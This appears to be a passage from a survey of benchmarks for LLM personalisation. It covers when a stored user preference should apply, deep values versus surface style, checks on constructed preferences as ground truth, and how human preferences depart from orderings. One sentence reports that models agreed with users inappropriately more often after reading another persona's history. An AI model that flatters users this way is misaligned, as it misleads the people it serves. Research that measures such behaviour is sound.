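The assistant that always applies the preference scores better on overlap, while the one that never applies it scores better on distance. The first assistant's distance increases by one point for the sleep request, where it has her preference backwards, and by half a point for the podcasts.

A tester can't tell from a single choice whether the assistant used the stored preference for rhythm to break a tie, because the user is happy with either podcast. The tester has to repeat the request with that preference removed or reversed and see whether the assistant's choice changes. Breaking the tie this way does no harm if the podcasts are otherwise equally good. But if the one with the quiet theme tune has better tax advice, the user strictly prefers it, and an assistant that gives weight to rhythm may still recommend the other.

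*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of trade-off by attaching preferences to multiple-choice questions with factual answers. Its dataset, PERG, has 7,200 examples. Some of the preferences are relevant to the question, such as a liking for concise answers when the question asks for a definition. Others are irrelevant, such as being vegan when the question asks what "natural language processing" means. Every response must be correct, and it must also follow the preference if the preference is relevant. This rule treats the user as indifferent between any two correct answers when none of her preferences is relevant.

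The *breakage rate* is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when it is given a preference. With relevant preferences, it was about 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B and 26% for Mistral 7B. Irrelevant preferences had nearly the same effect. For Llama 3 70B, the rate was 5.6% with a relevant preference, 5.5% with irrelevant ones and 6.9% with a mixture.

These figures suggest that some of the damage comes from adding text to the prompt, whatever the text says. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would help measure that effect. Some breakages may also be formatting failures. Okite and colleagues found that models were less likely to give a lettered option when the prompt included a preference, and the scorer needs the letter to mark the answer. In either case, the model may not have sacrificed accuracy to fit the user better.

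Okite and colleagues reduced breakage by having the model answer the question before it sees any preferences. A second step edits the answer to suit the user if necessary. This cut Llama 3 70B's breakage rate to about 1% with all three kinds of preferences. Irrelevant preferences also made it harder for models to follow the relevant one, even when the models got the facts right.

### Ignore, support or dominate

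Feng and colleagues, who imagined the user with trouble sleeping, divide the relevance of a stored preference into three levels. "Ignore" means the preference should not affect the response. "Support" means the response should include both general suggestions and some that reflect the preference. "Dominate" means the response should include only suggestions that reflect the preference.

The RPEval benchmark was built by generating everyday requests and then writing preferences to fit each label, which produced 8,255 combinations of a request and a preference. Human annotators reviewed more than 1,000 of these and initially agreed on 92%. The final test set has 953. The table shows how often people and models chose the correct label when they saw one preference at a time.

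| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

Only DeepSeek-V3 did better than random guessing (one in three) on "ignore", although the prompts told the models to judge whether the preference applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The table doesn't support this well, since the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score. Their results with several preferences at once fit the claim better. When a request came with three to eight irrelevant preferences, Qwen2.5-7B rejected all of them in 12% of cases, GPT-5 in none, and people in 75%.

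The "ignore" label covers both preferences that are irrelevant to a request and preferences that conflict with it. A taste for strong rhythms has no bearing on which tax podcast suits a user, but when she wants to sleep, the music she usually prefers becomes the worse choice. Applying the preference is a much more serious mistake in the second case, so an answer key for this kind of test should distinguish the two.

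*PairPref* (September 2026) keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. It has 1,227 pairs of situations based on 45 preferences, and the preference applies in only one situation of each pair. In one version of the test, the system chooses among the same four replies in both situations. In the other, it writes its own. When the eight models wrote their own replies, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. A system that always applies the preference would score 50% if each situation were scored separately, but it scores zero when both answers in a pair must be right.

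### Deciding and answering at the same time

A model may apply a preference in the wrong situation because it fails to identify the preference as irrelevant, or it may identify it as irrelevant and use it anyway. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) distinguishes between these explanations by having models label each stored preference "apply" or "suppress" and, separately, write a response.

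Part of RPEval and all of *BenchPreS* (2026) cover preferences that hold in some situations and not in others. BenchPreS has ten user profiles with 39 contexts each. On average, the model should apply 1.7 preferences per context and suppress 3.3, so a model that applies everything is wrong about two thirds of them. The table shows results on BenchPreS. *Leakage* is a judge's score from 1 to 10 for how strongly a response reflects the preferences that the model should have suppressed, so lower is better.

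| Model | Correct "suppress" labels, no response requested | Leakage, response only | Leakage, labels from a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 9.4 | 1.1 |

Gemma-4-31B labelled nearly all of the unsuitable preferences correctly, but used them anyway when asked only to write a response. Giving it the labels from a separate call solved most of the problem. Asking a model for labels and a response in a single call, however, could make the labels worse. For example, Ministral-3-8B's share of correct "suppress" labels fell from 84% to 19%.

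Jang and colleagues traced this drop to a bias towards "apply". They measured the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability of "apply" to its probability of "suppress" when it chose a label. Telling the model to write a personalised response after choosing the label raised this score by 0.3 to 5.2 on average, depending on the model and dataset. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of "apply" over "suppress" by about 2.7. Telling the model to write only "Task completed." had little effect or lowered the score.

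The models could still distinguish the two kinds of preference almost as well as before, because the scores for both had shifted in the same direction. Subtracting a constant from the scores therefore corrected many of the labels. It raised Ministral-3-8B's share of correct "suppress" labels from 15% to 71% on the part of BenchPreS that Jang and colleagues used for this test.

Separating the two steps helped less on RPEval, where leakage remained between 4.5 and 6.2. Some of this may be harmless coincidence. If a user likes short answers but this preference is irrelevant to her request, the model might still give a short answer because the question is simple. The judge would count that as leakage, even though she doesn't mind the length either way. A tester can estimate how often this happens by scoring responses from a model that never saw the preferences.

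On RPEval with explicitly stated preferences, Jang and colleagues' models also labelled 74% to 81% of irrelevant preferences correctly, compared with 6% to 38% in Feng and colleagues' original study. The later study used newer models, an English translation of the Chinese data and two labels instead of three, so it is unclear how much of the difference reflects progress.

### A value and a surface feature that coincide

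A system can also misjudge when a preference applies because it has misunderstood the preference itself. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. A system could infer that the patient values making informed decisions, or that the patient likes family doctors. The patient's past choices fit both explanations, just as the user's choices of short, jargon-free replies fitted both a taste for brevity and a taste for plain language.

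The Deep Value Benchmark deliberately pairs values with styles of language. An invented user might repeatedly choose an assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test then swaps the styles, and the system must predict whether the user would choose the informal assistant that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice.

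A utility function shows why the past choices can't determine which option the user would pick in the test. Let a be the user's weight on avoiding harm relative to promoting justice, and b the weight on formal relative to informal language. Each option scores +1 or −1 on each feature. The user originally chose an option with utility a + b over one with utility −a − b, which shows only that a + b > 0. In the test, the utilities are a − b and b − a, so the user picks the option that avoids harm if a > b. The past choices fit a > b and b > a equally well. More examples of the same kind don't help, and the models did no better with 40 examples than with five.

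Ashkinaze and colleagues combined 11 values with 20 surface features. Six of the values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and repairing past wrongs. The other five are social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. The scenarios cover eight areas, including healthcare, finance and education. The *deep value generalisation rate* is the share of test questions on which a model picks the option that matches the value.

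Nine models averaged 0.30, with individual scores from 0.23 to 0.40, all below the 0.50 expected from random guessing between two options. They usually learned the surface feature from the examples rather than the deep value. The larger model in a family usually did no better than the smaller one. Having the models reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and telling them explicitly to generalise the deep value raised it only to 0.33. This last result is the most damaging, because the instruction removed the ambiguity about which of the two to generalise. The models date from April 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

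Three studies with human participants support the materials:

- **The features differ in depth.** On a scale from −2 (deep value) to +2 (shallow preference), participants gave the values an average of −0.98 and the candidate surface features 0.34. Leaving out neutral ratings, they classified 70% correctly across all the candidates, and 90% when the surface features were limited to those that Ashkinaze and colleagues selected.
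- **Values can predict choices.** Participants learned which value a user preferred, then predicted which of two assistants the user would choose. They picked the one with that value in 91% of 200 trials.
- **The descriptions match their labels.** Participants matched descriptions of assistants to the intended combinations of values and surface features in 98% of 210 trials.

But none of these studies had people do the models' task. In the study of choices, participants knew the user's value from the start, so the 91% can't be compared with the models' 0.30. A fairer comparison would show people the same ambiguous examples and ask them the same test questions. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the models failing and how much from reasonable readings of ambiguous evidence.

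### What makes a value deep

Only a constructed user lets a researcher separate the two theories this cleanly, because she can make a value and a surface feature coincide in every choice and stipulate that the value is the real reason. In a real person's history, the two would rarely coincide every time, and any exceptions would give the system clues. Even if they did, the researcher wouldn't know which one had driven the choices. She could offer the person the swapped options and record what they chose, but many people probably care about both features to some degree.

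Ashkinaze and colleagues base this stipulation on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first- and second-order desires. A first-order desire is for something a person simply wants, such as an assistant with a particular accent, while a second-order desire is for something the person wants to want, such as loyalty. People are also more likely to think someone is at fault in a disagreement about values than in one about accents.

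Frankfurt's distinction is about which desires a person endorses, but the test questions are about which option the user would choose. Someone can wish to be more patient and still choose the fastest service every time. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that values don't always guide choices and that models can't reasonably be expected to score 1. They suggest differences between models, or changes over time, may be more informative than the raw rate.

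Calling a feature shallow also assumes that the user has no important reason for wanting it. Most people may see formal address as a matter of taste, but someone whom staff have often talked down to could see it as a sign of respect. In the utility function, the designer assumes that a > b for every user and every pairing of value and surface feature.

A second set of constructed users could test whether models do more than apply a general rule about what matters. These users would give the surface feature more weight than the value (b > a), so they would choose the formal assistant in the test. Each user's history would then need at least one past choice in which the value and the surface feature favoured different options. A system that had learned about the individual would predict that users in the first set choose by the value and users in the second by the surface feature. A system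 that always favoured deep values would be wrong about half of the users.

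## Checking that constructed preferences can serve as ground truth

A researcher who invents a user can stipulate that the user cares more about formal language than about avoiding harm, and this is true by definition. Such preferences may still be useless as ground truth if they contradict each other, if the user's history doesn't reveal them, or if a system can guess them without reading the history. Researchers can check for these faults without claiming that the user resembles a real person.

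| Check | Test |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Search the key for contradictions and cycles |
| Recoverability | Give a careful reader the evidence and ask what the user prefers |
| Guessability | Score the system with no user information, then with another user's |
| Disagreement | Measure how well one shared model predicts every user's choices |
| Separation from quality | Have people rate personal fit apart from correctness and helpfulness |
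| Scorer reliability | Compare the scorer's verdicts with people's |
| Plausibility | Ask people whether such a user could hold the preference |

### Contradictions and cycles

Orderings that come from sorted piles or utilities can't contain cycles, so this check matters most for keys made of separate pairwise labels. If there are no ties, a researcher can count the cycles of three from each option's number of wins. In any trio without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two, and an option with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 trios. The sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all options is therefore the number of trios without a cycle, and the remaining trios are cycles.

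Five dishes form ten trios. If the dishes have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, the sum is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so there are no cycles. If they have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9, so the three dishes with 2 wins form a cycle.

Checking written preferences requires reading them rather than applying a formula. For *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with 1,000 invented users and more than 20,000 preferences, and removed preferences that contradicted or repeated others. But an apparent contradiction can be a real change in what the user wants. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants vegetarian recipes and later, after starting a fitness routine, asks for high-protein meals. A filter that ignores dates and situations would delete such changes, which some tests are meant to cover.

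In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) weigh the conflicting evidence instead. They infer preferences from over a million logged reactions to social-media posts. Each explicit action that supports a preference, such as a like, adds one point, and each implicit one, such as lingering on a post, adds half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term one needs 3. They count contradictory evidence against a preference and drop the weak ones.

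These thresholds don't establish that any one person has the preference. The source data pools the histories of about ten real users with similar interests and resamples them into synthetic users, so 20 supporting likes may have come from several people.

### Whether the evidence reveals the preference

If nothing in a user's history indicates that she hates coriander, an assistant that suggests it has made no mistake, even if the suggestion contradicts the answer key. The obvious test is to give people the same evidence and see whether they can work out the preference, as Guo and colleagues did.

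PersonaMem-v2 rejects a generated question if a chatbot can answer it without the user's history, if the "correct" option misstates the preference, or if a wrong option also fits. Only about 30% of the questions survive, but none of the listed filters checks whether a careful reader can answer the question *with* the history.

That makes the results hard to interpret. OpenAI's models scored between 37% and 48%, where random guessing among the four options would give 25%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models reason poorly about implicit hints, partly because removing unrelated conversations didn't help. But the same pattern would appear if the conversations contained too little evidence of the users' preferences. The evidence may be there, since a small Qwen3 model reached 55% after training on questions about other users. However, GPT-5 wrote and checked all the questions, so the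 small model may partly have learned to recognize how GPT-5 writes correct answers. Testing human readers on the same questions would resolve most of this uncertainty.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference labels follow from the rubrics used to construct them. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from an existing dataset, each with a *rubric*, a list of about five things that the user wants an answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to follow the rubric and one to avoid it. When given the rubric, the same model picked the better answer 98% to 99% of the time, which shows that the labels follow from the rubric. The evidence that the rubric follows from the user's profile, which consists of up to ten of her earlier posts, is less encouraging, because adding the raw profile made general reward models less accurate.

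### Scores without any user information

Suppose a system picks the response that the user prefers in 75% of pairs. If the same system reaches 70% without the user's profile, the profile has added only five of a possible 30 points:

share of the possible gain = (score with profile − score without) / (100% − score without) = 5 / 30 ≈ 17%

If the system had scored 50% without the profile, a rise to the same 75% would be half of the possible gain. In a test with 200 pairs, the five-point difference would be ten pairs. This test needs the score without a profile, just as the in-car study needed the all-tied baseline.

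The best score on Personalized RewardBench is 75.94%, which Ma and colleagues present as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation. But they withheld the user's profile in that experiment, because most reward models aren't trained to use one. The score therefore measures how much of the answer key Gemini 3 Flash can guess without the profile. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal rubrics and generally good advice. In one case, the rubric called for guidance on talking to a supervisor, which would help nearly anyone with that workplace problem.

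They also fine-tuned reward models with access to user profiles, and the best of these reached 70.5%. A future system that uses the profile and scores 78% would be only about two points above a model given no information about the user, even though it might look like an advance in personalisation.

### Preferences that go against the stereotype

A system can also guess preferences from the user's demographics. If the answer key lists video games for a young man and gardening for a retired woman, a system that uses only age and sex will score well.

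PersonaMem-v2 counters this by giving each user a mixture of stereotypical, neutral and anti-stereotypical preferences. GPT-5 first proposes a preference for a persona, such as pressing flowers for a lorry driver (an invented example). It then infers, from the preference alone, who is most likely to hold it. The preference counts as stereotypical if the inferred person is similar to the original persona, and anti-stereotypical if the two are dissimilar.

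| Type of preference | Average accuracy of the models |
|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Anti-stereotypical | 33.0% |

The 16-point gap between the top and bottom rows suggests that the models rely on what is typical of a group, provided the histories reveal both types equally clearly. An overall average would not have shown the gap.

Mixing stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences matters as much as including anti-stereotypical ones. If half the preferences are stereotypical and each question has two options, a system that always follows the stereotype scores 50%, the same as random guessing. If every preference were anti-stereotypical, a system could score well by always choosing against the stereotype. CUPID's backstories also make preferences hard to guess from common sense, but they don't sort preferences by whether they are stereotypical. The sorting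 here depends on GPT-5's idea of a stereotype, which may differ from other models' or people's.

### Another user's history

Removing a user's history also shortens the prompt and takes away useful examples, so the score may fall for reasons unrelated to her preferences. Many researchers therefore swap in someone else's history. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that this changes the subject matter too. If a motorist's history replaces a cook's, a system may do worse on a cooking question because it has lost the recipes, even if it never used the cook's tastes.

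A better control uses other people's material on the same subject. *Less Is Personal* (2026) compares several replacements, including whole profiles and records matched on content and relevance, and rejects any record without three close matches. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests models that predict a person's judgements from earlier ones, and compares each person's own examples with the same number from other people. A person's own examples had almost no advantage when the model saw only one, but the advantage grew with the number of examples, as one would expect if the model was learning about that person. The advantage was positive for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness.

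Another persona's history can also change how a model responds. In Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), *From Preference Data to Personalization*, models agreed with users inappropriately more often after reading a conversation with a different persona, and slightly less often after reading a long analytical text. It is therefore worth testing models with no history as well as with the wrong persona's history.

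Constructed users allow a cleaner control than real users. A researcher can write two versions of a user's history, keeping the topics and length the same and reversing only the preference, much as the paired tests of context change only the situation.

### How much the users disagree

If all users want the same thing, a system can satisfy them without adapting to each one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods for predicting preferences on three datasets with different levels of disagreement. TL;DR contains five human annotators' comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Their version of PersonalLLM has eight users, each a single reward model. P-SOUPS has six synthetic users with deliberately opposed preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.

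| | TL;DR | PersonalLLM | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which any user disagrees | 49% | 87% | 100% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users dissent | 27% | 16% | 98% |
| Accuracy of one model for all users | 64% | 74% | 49% |
| Accuracy of the best personalised method | 68% | 88% | 86% |

Personalisation added 4 points on TL;DR, 14 on PersonalLLM and 37 on P-SOUPS. The shared model did no better than chance on P-SOUPS because the opposed preferences cancel out when someone pools them. Dong and colleagues report that differences between methods reach 36% when users strongly disagree. This matches the gap on P-SOUPS between the best method, at 86%, and one that merely adds a user ID to the prompt, at 50%. (One method that retrieves past examples was near chance on every dataset. If it counts, the spread on PersonalLLM is just as wide.)

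A large gain on P-SOUPS is good evidence that a method can tell users apart, but Dong and colleagues call the dataset's near-universal disagreement an artifact of how it was built. The small gain on TL;DR is ambiguous. Each annotator agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, which leaves little to personalise, but the models didn't come close to that level, so they hadn't fully learned even the preferences the annotators shared.

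Dong and colleagues define the *room for personalisation* as the gap between the accuracy of a shared model and the consistency of the users' own choices. Synthetic users are perfectly consistent, so the ceiling on accuracy is 100%. The ceiling for TL;DR is unknown because the data doesn't include repeated judgements.

Averages can also hide a user who disagrees with the rest. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model predicted 35% of that user's choices, and the method with the best average predicted 57%. A separate model trained only on that user's data reached 71%.

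In the same study, Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can reduce safety and reasoning performance by up to 20%. They started with a reward model that already did well on both and trained it further on each dataset. After training on P-SOUPS, accuracy on safety questions fell from 92% to 82% when each user had a separate model, and to 70% when all users shared one. Reasoning accuracy fell from 84% to 77% with separate models and to 58% with a shared one. Training on these preferences evidently did damage, but the shared model lost more accuracy than the separate ones, so the results don't support blaming personalisation. P-SOUPS covers only expertise, informativeness and style, so a model can fit its preferences well while getting worse at things they don't cover, such as safety and reasoning.

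### Personal fit and general quality

A system may match a user's choices simply because it can tell good options from bad ones. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) shows this with product ratings. In four shopping domains, simple averages of a user's past ratings and an item's quality did as well as the best methods, even though they ignore individual taste. If a generous reviewer averages 4.6 stars and a popular kettle averages 4.8, a guess of 4.7 will usually be close. The proposed remedy begins by subtracting the user's average from each of her ratings, so four stars from this reviewer counts as below her average.

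People can rate the quality and fit of written answers separately. Ma and colleagues had five annotators and a final checker rate both answers to each of the 2,830 questions from 1 to 5. The table gives the range of average ratings across three subject areas.

| | Answer that follows the rubric | Answer that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
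| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Personal rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The answers differ far more in personal fit than in anything else, which is what the benchmark needs. But Ma and colleagues overstate this by saying that the answers differ *exclusively* in personal fit, since the rejected answers are also worse on every general measure, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, even after two rounds of corrections. A model with no information about the user can exploit that difference, which may explain part of the 75.94%. Rerunning the models only on pairs with equal general ratings would show how much.

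Style also helps a little in predicting the preferred answer. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the preferred answer up to 65% of the time. That is well above 50%, though Ma and colleagues find it reassuring because it is far from perfect. Their paraphrasing test is more convincing. Rewriting every answer in different words changed the accuracy of six reward models by about two points at most, so those models weren't relying much on the original wording.

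### Whether the scorer can be trusted

Ma and colleagues also had an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, score each answer against the rubric. It agreed with the human ratings about which answer was better in 97.5% of the 2,830 pairs. It rated most of the remaining pairs as ties, and preferred the answer people had rated lower in only nine.

This shows that the judge can apply a rubric when one answer follows it and the other is written to avoid it. People's average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.97 for the first kind of answer and 0.12 for the second, so few cases were close. Agreement could be considerably lower on ordinary responses, which differ much less.

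An evaluator can also react to the mere presence of a profile. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tests for this by keeping the responses fixed and changing what the evaluator knows. An evaluator shown no profile preferred the response written without one in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 54.8% when shown the user's true profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this shift, so that part depends on the match between user and profile. The other 43%, or about three percentage points, remained, although the paper concludes that the match is responsible for the shift, not the presence of profile text. With only the blind and true-profile results, the whole shift would have looked like an effect of the user's preferences.

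Even a reliable benchmark score may not predict how well a reward model chooses between answers. Ma and colleagues had six reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, then scored the chosen answers against the rubrics. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second at this task. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and performance on the task was 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two earlier benchmarks correlated less well, at 0.09, but six models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

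### What a rating of "plausible" can establish

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated users of an assistant that offers help without being asked. They sampled 1,000 personas from a collection based on US census statistics, and GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each. The simulated users' reactions to the assistant's offers produced about 100,000 examples of preferences about matters such as when to interrupt and how much to explain.

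Five raters reviewed 600 examples and gave 1,000 ratings in total. They marked 67.4% as usable, 24.9% as borderline and 7.7% as unusable. On five-point scales, the preferences averaged 4.00 for realism and 3.88 for fit with the profile.

Xuan and colleagues also compared the activities with the American Time Use Survey, after weighting its respondents to match the personas.

| Activity | Simulated users | Survey |
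|---|---|---|
| Work and productivity | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| Health and wellness | 17.0% | 21.0% |
| Cooking | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| Entertainment | 10.0% | 17.4% |
| Transport | 8.0% | 17.4% |
| Cleaning and maintenance | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Social | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Miscellaneous | 11.0% | 9.9% |

Xuan and colleagues call the schedules plausible at the population level, which is generous, since about a quarter of the simulated activities would have to change category to match the survey. The simulated users do nearly four times as much work and less than half as much travelling as the survey respondents. This might not matter for testing an office assistant, but an in-car assistant would not be tested enough with drivers.

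Even a perfect match would not show whether the preferences are true of anyone. A nurse who works nights could plausibly want no reminders before two in the afternoon, because she may be asleep. She could also plausibly want all her reminders at eight in the morning, because she may deal with them as soon as she gets home. A rater who sees either preference alone could reasonably give it a 4, but they can't both describe the same nurse. And if only 30% of such nurses wanted the morning reminders, that preference would still be plausible but wrong for the other 70%.

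Researchers can test how informative plausibility ratings are by having people also rate the reverse of each preference. If a preference and its reverse both score 4, the ratings can weed out absurd preferences but can't help choose between the two versions. PersonaMem-v3 has a similar safeguard for a model that checks whether a preference fits a deeper motive. It mixes decoy preferences in with the real candidates to detect whether the model accepts preferences too readily.

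Selecting preferences for plausibility can also make them easier to guess. Raters may well find a lorry driver who presses flowers less realistic than one who likes country music. If the researcher drops the flower pressing for that reason, the stereotype predicts the answer key better. Xuan and colleagues describe their ratings as evidence of plausibility in context, not as proof of realism about individuals. An invented user's preference is true because the researcher stipulates it, so a low rating is a reason to check the profile for mistakes but not an automatic reason to delete the preference.

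## How people's own preferences differ from constructed ones

A researcher who gives an invented user a preference ordering assumes that the user ranks or ties every pair of options, regardless of what else is available, and that these preferences stay the same over time. Several experiments test these assumptions on people. Most concern gift cards, travel or kidney transplants, so they show how human preferences can depart from an ordering but not how often chatbot users' preferences do.

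### Ties between gift cards

Most choice experiments make people pick exactly one option, so people can't show when they like several equally. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people in St Andrews could pick as many options as they liked. The six options were pairs of £10 gift cards for local supermarkets, coffee shops, restaurants and a bookshop. Each participant saw 50 menus of two, three or four options, and knew that one menu, drawn at random at the end, would determine which gift cards they took home.

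The payment rule rewarded honest answers. Everyone started with £2.40. A participant who had picked some but not all of the options on the drawn menu made a final choice from it, and lost £1.20 if she chose an option she hadn't picked. A participant who had picked everything received one of the options at random and kept the full £2.40. Picking everything therefore had no downside if she liked all the options equally, but otherwise she could get a prize she liked less.

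On menus of two options, participants picked both 16% of the time. Gerasimou measured how well each person's choices fit a preference ranking, with ties allowed, by counting the fewest choices he had to delete for the rest to fit. Only five people needed no deletions. The average was about 11 deletions out of 50, while each of 10,000 simulated people who chose at random needed at least 25.

For 100 of the 138 participants, 15 or fewer deletions were enough. The best-fitting orderings for 83 of these 100 contained at least one tie, so a strict ranking would have been wrong for most of them. The 100 averaged 3.3 tied pairs out of a possible 15. The in-car user probably ties more than half of all pairs, but a car contains a lot of clutter, whereas Gerasimou chose gift cards that everyone would want.

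### "Equally good" and "I can't compare them"

Someone who picks both options on a menu may like them equally, or may be unable to compare them and want to put off the decision. Gerasimou's payment rule doesn't separate these cases, because it assumes every participant has a complete ordering. Some of the ties may not be real. Participants who picked more options on average were less consistent, and so were those who took longer to choose. Gerasimou suggests some of them may have had no clear preferences.

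A small bonus can distinguish indifference from indecision. Suppose a participant picks both the bookshop option and the supermarket option, and the experimenter then adds £1 in cash to the bookshop option. If she liked the two equally, the bonus will make her prefer the bookshop option. If she still can't decide, she wasn't indifferent. The bonus has to be large enough for her to care about, because a person whose preferences form a semiorder would ignore a very small one. A researcher who bases a constructed user on interviews could ask this follow-up question before recording a tie.

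### Flipping a coin for a kidney

In McElfresh, Chan and colleagues' *Indecision Modeling* (2020), participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They knew each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the first study, 62 participants could choose to flip a coin, and another 60 had to pick a patient. Both groups answered 15 questions.

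| | Patient favoured by the majority | Other patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Coin not allowed | 83% | 17% | – |

If people chose the coin flip because they had no preference, those who would have flipped should split evenly when they have to pick a patient. The favoured patient would then get about 77% of the forced choices, but the actual figure was 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues reject the hypothesis of an even split. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of would-be coin flips went to the favoured patient when the coin wasn't available. These participants apparently leaned towards one patient but preferred not to act on that leaning.

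In one of the paper's examples, two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin did. They may have thought that one drink a week was too trivial to decide who gets a kidney. Whether the answer key should contain a strict preference or a tie here depends on what the system is for. If the system must choose, the key should use the forced choices. If it can hand the decision back, the key should contain a tie, and an assistant that picks the lighter drinker oversteps.

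A second study asked each person 40 questions to compare possible reasons for flipping a coin. Of the 106 participants who flipped at least once, 29 were best described by a model in which people flip when the patients are too close in value, which is the threshold rule behind a semiorder. Another 22 were best described by a model in which people flip when both patients have strong claims, and 30 by a neural network that doesn't specify a reason. Each person gave only 20 answers for fitting the models and 20 for testing them, so the best model for any individual is uncertain. Still, it seems safe to conclude that people flip for different reasons.

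People probably decline to choose more often when a stranger's life is at stake than when they are picking a restaurant, so the 30% figure is probably too high for most uses of an assistant.

### When another option changes the odds

A constructed user who chooses at random, with odds set by her utilities, usually obeys a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). It requires that the relative odds of choosing x or y stay the same whatever else is on offer. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, write it as

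P(x | A) / P(y | A) = P(x | B) / P(y | B)

for any two sets A and B that both contain x and y. The Bradley–Terry rule satisfies this condition when researchers extend it to larger sets. Each option's chance is then proportional to e^u(x), so the odds of x against y are e^(u(x) − u(y)), and no other option appears in the formula.

Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a black umbrella or a raincoat, and someone adds a red umbrella that is otherwise identical to the black one. Under IIA, the black umbrella and the raincoat must remain equally likely, so each of the three options has a one-in-three chance. But she may well decide between an umbrella and a raincoat first, then pick a colour. In that case, the raincoat stays at 50% and each umbrella gets 25%. The odds of the black umbrella against the raincoat have fallen from 1:1 to 1:2, which violates IIA.

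Seshadri and colleagues reject independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in SFWork and SFShop, two widely used datasets on how people in the San Francisco area travel to work and to the shops. This doesn't prove that any individual violates IIA. Suppose half of all travellers nearly always take a black umbrella and the other half a raincoat. If a red umbrella is then offered too, the umbrella half divides between the two colours, and the pooled choices are about 50% raincoat, 25% black umbrella and 25% red umbrella. Yet each traveller's own odds of taking a black umbrella rather than a raincoat are the same as before.

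Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, checked for this kind of mixture. They asked people which of several foods was most similar to a target food. IIA failed about as badly in randomly chosen sets of foods as in sets designed to make it fail. A separate test found no sign that the respondents fell into different groups, so the other foods in the set seem to have influenced people's answers. Preferences may behave differently from these judgements of similarity.

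Building such effects into a constructed user takes many more parameters. In Seshadri and colleagues' model, every option can raise or lower the utility of every other option, which requires 1,559 parameters for the 40 objects in the in-car study, compared with 39 under IIA. Nobody can estimate those parameters if all the choice sets are the same size, and much of the preference data for chatbots consists of pairs. If x and y never appear together with a third option, the data can't show whether a third option would change the odds between them. A constructed user who obeys IIA could match such data perfectly and still poorly predict how people choose from a list of five suggestions.

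### What people say they want and what they reward

Written preferences are useful only if what people say they want is related to what they choose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, whose participants rated the importance of several qualities before scoring any replies. The researchers devised a text measure for each of seven qualities. They counted numbers and capitalised words to measure factuality, and cautious phrases such as "seek professional advice" to measure safety.

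Participants who said they cared more about a quality, such as factuality, hardly gave more credit to replies with more of it, such as those dense with facts. Averaged over the seven qualities, a stated priority one standard deviation higher went with only 0.09 extra points on the 100-point scale for each standard deviation of the matching text measure, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

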